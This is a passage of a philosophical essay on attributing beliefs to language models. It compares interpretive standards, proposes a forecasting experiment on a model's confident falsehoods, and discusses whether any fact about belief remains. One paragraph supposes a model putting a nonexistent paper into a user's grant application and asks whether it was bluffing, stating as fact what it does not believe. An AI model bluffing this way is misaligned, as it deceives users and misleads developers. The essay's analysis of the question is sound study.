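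Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question of stable action is open. They think it is easier to answer for philosophers who identify beliefs with internal states, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Interpretationists have to rely on behaviour, but they have more of it to study as agents take on longer tasks.

### Choosing by purpose

None of these arguments shows that a capable post-trained model has no beliefs, so the interpreter still has to choose a variant. She could start from what she wants to know. Friedman and Duede list several practical questions that motivate the search for mental states in models, including how to steer the models, when to trust them and whether we can predict them.

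To find out what a model's words refer to, an interpreter can use Grandy's requirement of causal contact, which works best for names, or the agreement variant, which works well for common words such as "billion".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's words mean nothing, but they recommend a similar rule as a useful pretence. When a model answers a question about flying mammals by naming the bat, they say we should take "bat" to mean the animal, because we are most likely to learn something from that reading. The rule has the same weakness as maximizing agreement, since the most instructive reading may not fit the rest of what the model writes.

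Coherence is the better guide for predicting a model's next answer, because whether a statement is true matters less than whether the model will build on it, as it did with the botanist's paper. The principle of humanity also helps when the model makes the kinds of mistakes people make.

Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer may not need to attribute beliefs to the model. If a pharmacist knows that a model has been right about 98 of the last 100 drug interactions she checked, she has most of the information she needs. This record is close to the agreement count for a single subject. But attributing beliefs can help her decide how to check an answer, since asking again may expose a guess but not a firm false belief.

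### Choosing by prediction

Predictive success is a more direct way to compare the variants. Researchers could collect 200 confident falsehoods from one model, half of them misconceptions that people share and half fabrications with no human explanation. They should include only those the model repeats in at least 18 of 20 samples, so that the two groups are equally consistent.

Three interpreters would then see the same answers and some of the model's other statements on each subject. Each would apply one variant and record which beliefs she attributes to the model. Until then, the researchers would hold back the model's other behaviour, such as its answers to indirect questions, the bets it accepts, the catalogue entries it writes and its responses to corrections.

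Predicting actions also depends on what the model wants, so all three should assume the same desire, such as wanting to complete the user's task correctly. They should also turn attributions into forecasts in the same way, perhaps with a probability of 0.9 that the model will act on a claim if they attribute belief in it and 0.3 if they don't.

The researchers could give each forecast a Brier score, counting 1 if the model acted on the claim and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one interpreter says that the model believes in the botanist's paper and another says that it doesn't:

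| | Score if she attributes the belief | Score if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts as if the paper exists | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| The model does not | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Lower scores are better. Over many tasks, attributing the belief scores better if the model acts on the claim more than 60% of the time. The variants' scores can differ only on falsehoods about which the interpreters disagree, so the 200 falsehoods should include many like the botanist's paper.

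The test also needs a competitor that attributes no beliefs. It could be a simple program that forecasts the model's behaviour from how often the model has made each statement and how it behaved in similar tasks. Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The model acts on falsehoods about subjects where it is mostly right, but not on those about subjects where it is mostly wrong | Agreement, with a separate threshold for each subject |
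| The model acts on falsehoods that fit its other statements, whatever their origin | Coherence |
| The model acts on shared misconceptions but not on fabrications, even when both fit its other statements equally well | Humanity, with human explanations only |
| The program forecasts as well as the best interpreter | Attributing no beliefs, at least for prediction |

If the model acted on 80 of the 100 misconceptions and 35 of the 100 fabrications, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, and requiring a human explanation would look justified. If the figures were 80 and 70, chance could easily explain the difference. The test would be less useful for distinguishing coherence from the version of humanity that accepts technical explanations, because that version already requires beliefs to affect other behaviour.

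Friedman and Duede suggest also checking whether a model's answers change with the stakes. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial. Acceptance changes with the stakes, but belief should change only with the evidence. The researchers could ask the model about the botanist's paper in a casual chat, then again when the user is about to cite it in court, without adding any evidence. Even a model that believed in the paper could reasonably be somewhat more cautious the second time. But if the model's stated probability fell from 0.9 to 0.2, it would be hard to say that it had believed in the paper all along.

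Prediction can't settle every choice, such as whether the model has beliefs about France or only about what books say about France. Choosing a variant by how well it predicts also assumes that prediction matters more than any other purpose.

### Whether any fact remains

If each variant suits a different purpose, an interpreter could use all of them. Browning and Theunissen defend a similar pluralism about explaining models' odd behaviour. The objection is that this leaves no fact about what a model believes. A model would believe in the botanist's paper when someone wants to predict the model's behaviour, but not when someone else asks whether its error makes sense in human terms, even though the model and its behaviour are the same in both cases.

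Some relativity of this kind is harmless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. He is tall for his age but not for a human being, and his height is the same whichever standard we use. Similarly, the model may count as believing in the paper by the standard of coherence but not by the standard of human explanation, and the facts about what it will say and do are the same under both.

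An interpretationist can't accept conflicting standards so easily. Malik's height stays the same whoever we compare him with, but on the interpretationist's view no deeper fact about belief stays fixed when the interpretation changes. Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't help either, because a temperature in one scale converts exactly into the other, while "it believes in the paper" doesn't convert into "it has no belief about the paper". Lewis would probably say that if two standards disagree this much, at least one of them leaves something out.

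The disagreement can matter in practice. Suppose the model puts the botanist's paper in a user's grant application, and the developer wants to know whether it was being dishonest. If the model believed in the paper, it made a sincere mistake. If not, it stated something as fact without believing it, which is closer to bluffing. The developer can't just say that each answer is right for some purpose, because she has to decide whether to correct what the model has learned or stop rewarding it for bluffing.

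We can keep some facts about what a model believes by saying that it definitely believes something when every reasonable standard supports the attribution, and definitely doesn't when none does. Philosophers often treat vague words like "tall" this way. On this view, the model definitely believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that cakes bake at 450°F, and it definitely has no belief about the chemist's exact birthday. Only cases like the botanist's paper, where reasonable standards disagree, remain unsettled.

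Goldstein and Levinstein mention that our concepts may not settle how to describe systems so unlike us, and that we may need to design new ones. For the botanist's paper, the developer could start by recording separately whether the model acts on the claim, whether it gives the claim up when shown good evidence against it, and whether it stops making the claim when wrong answers are penalized. She would then know what to change in training, even if nobody could agree whether to call the model's state a belief.
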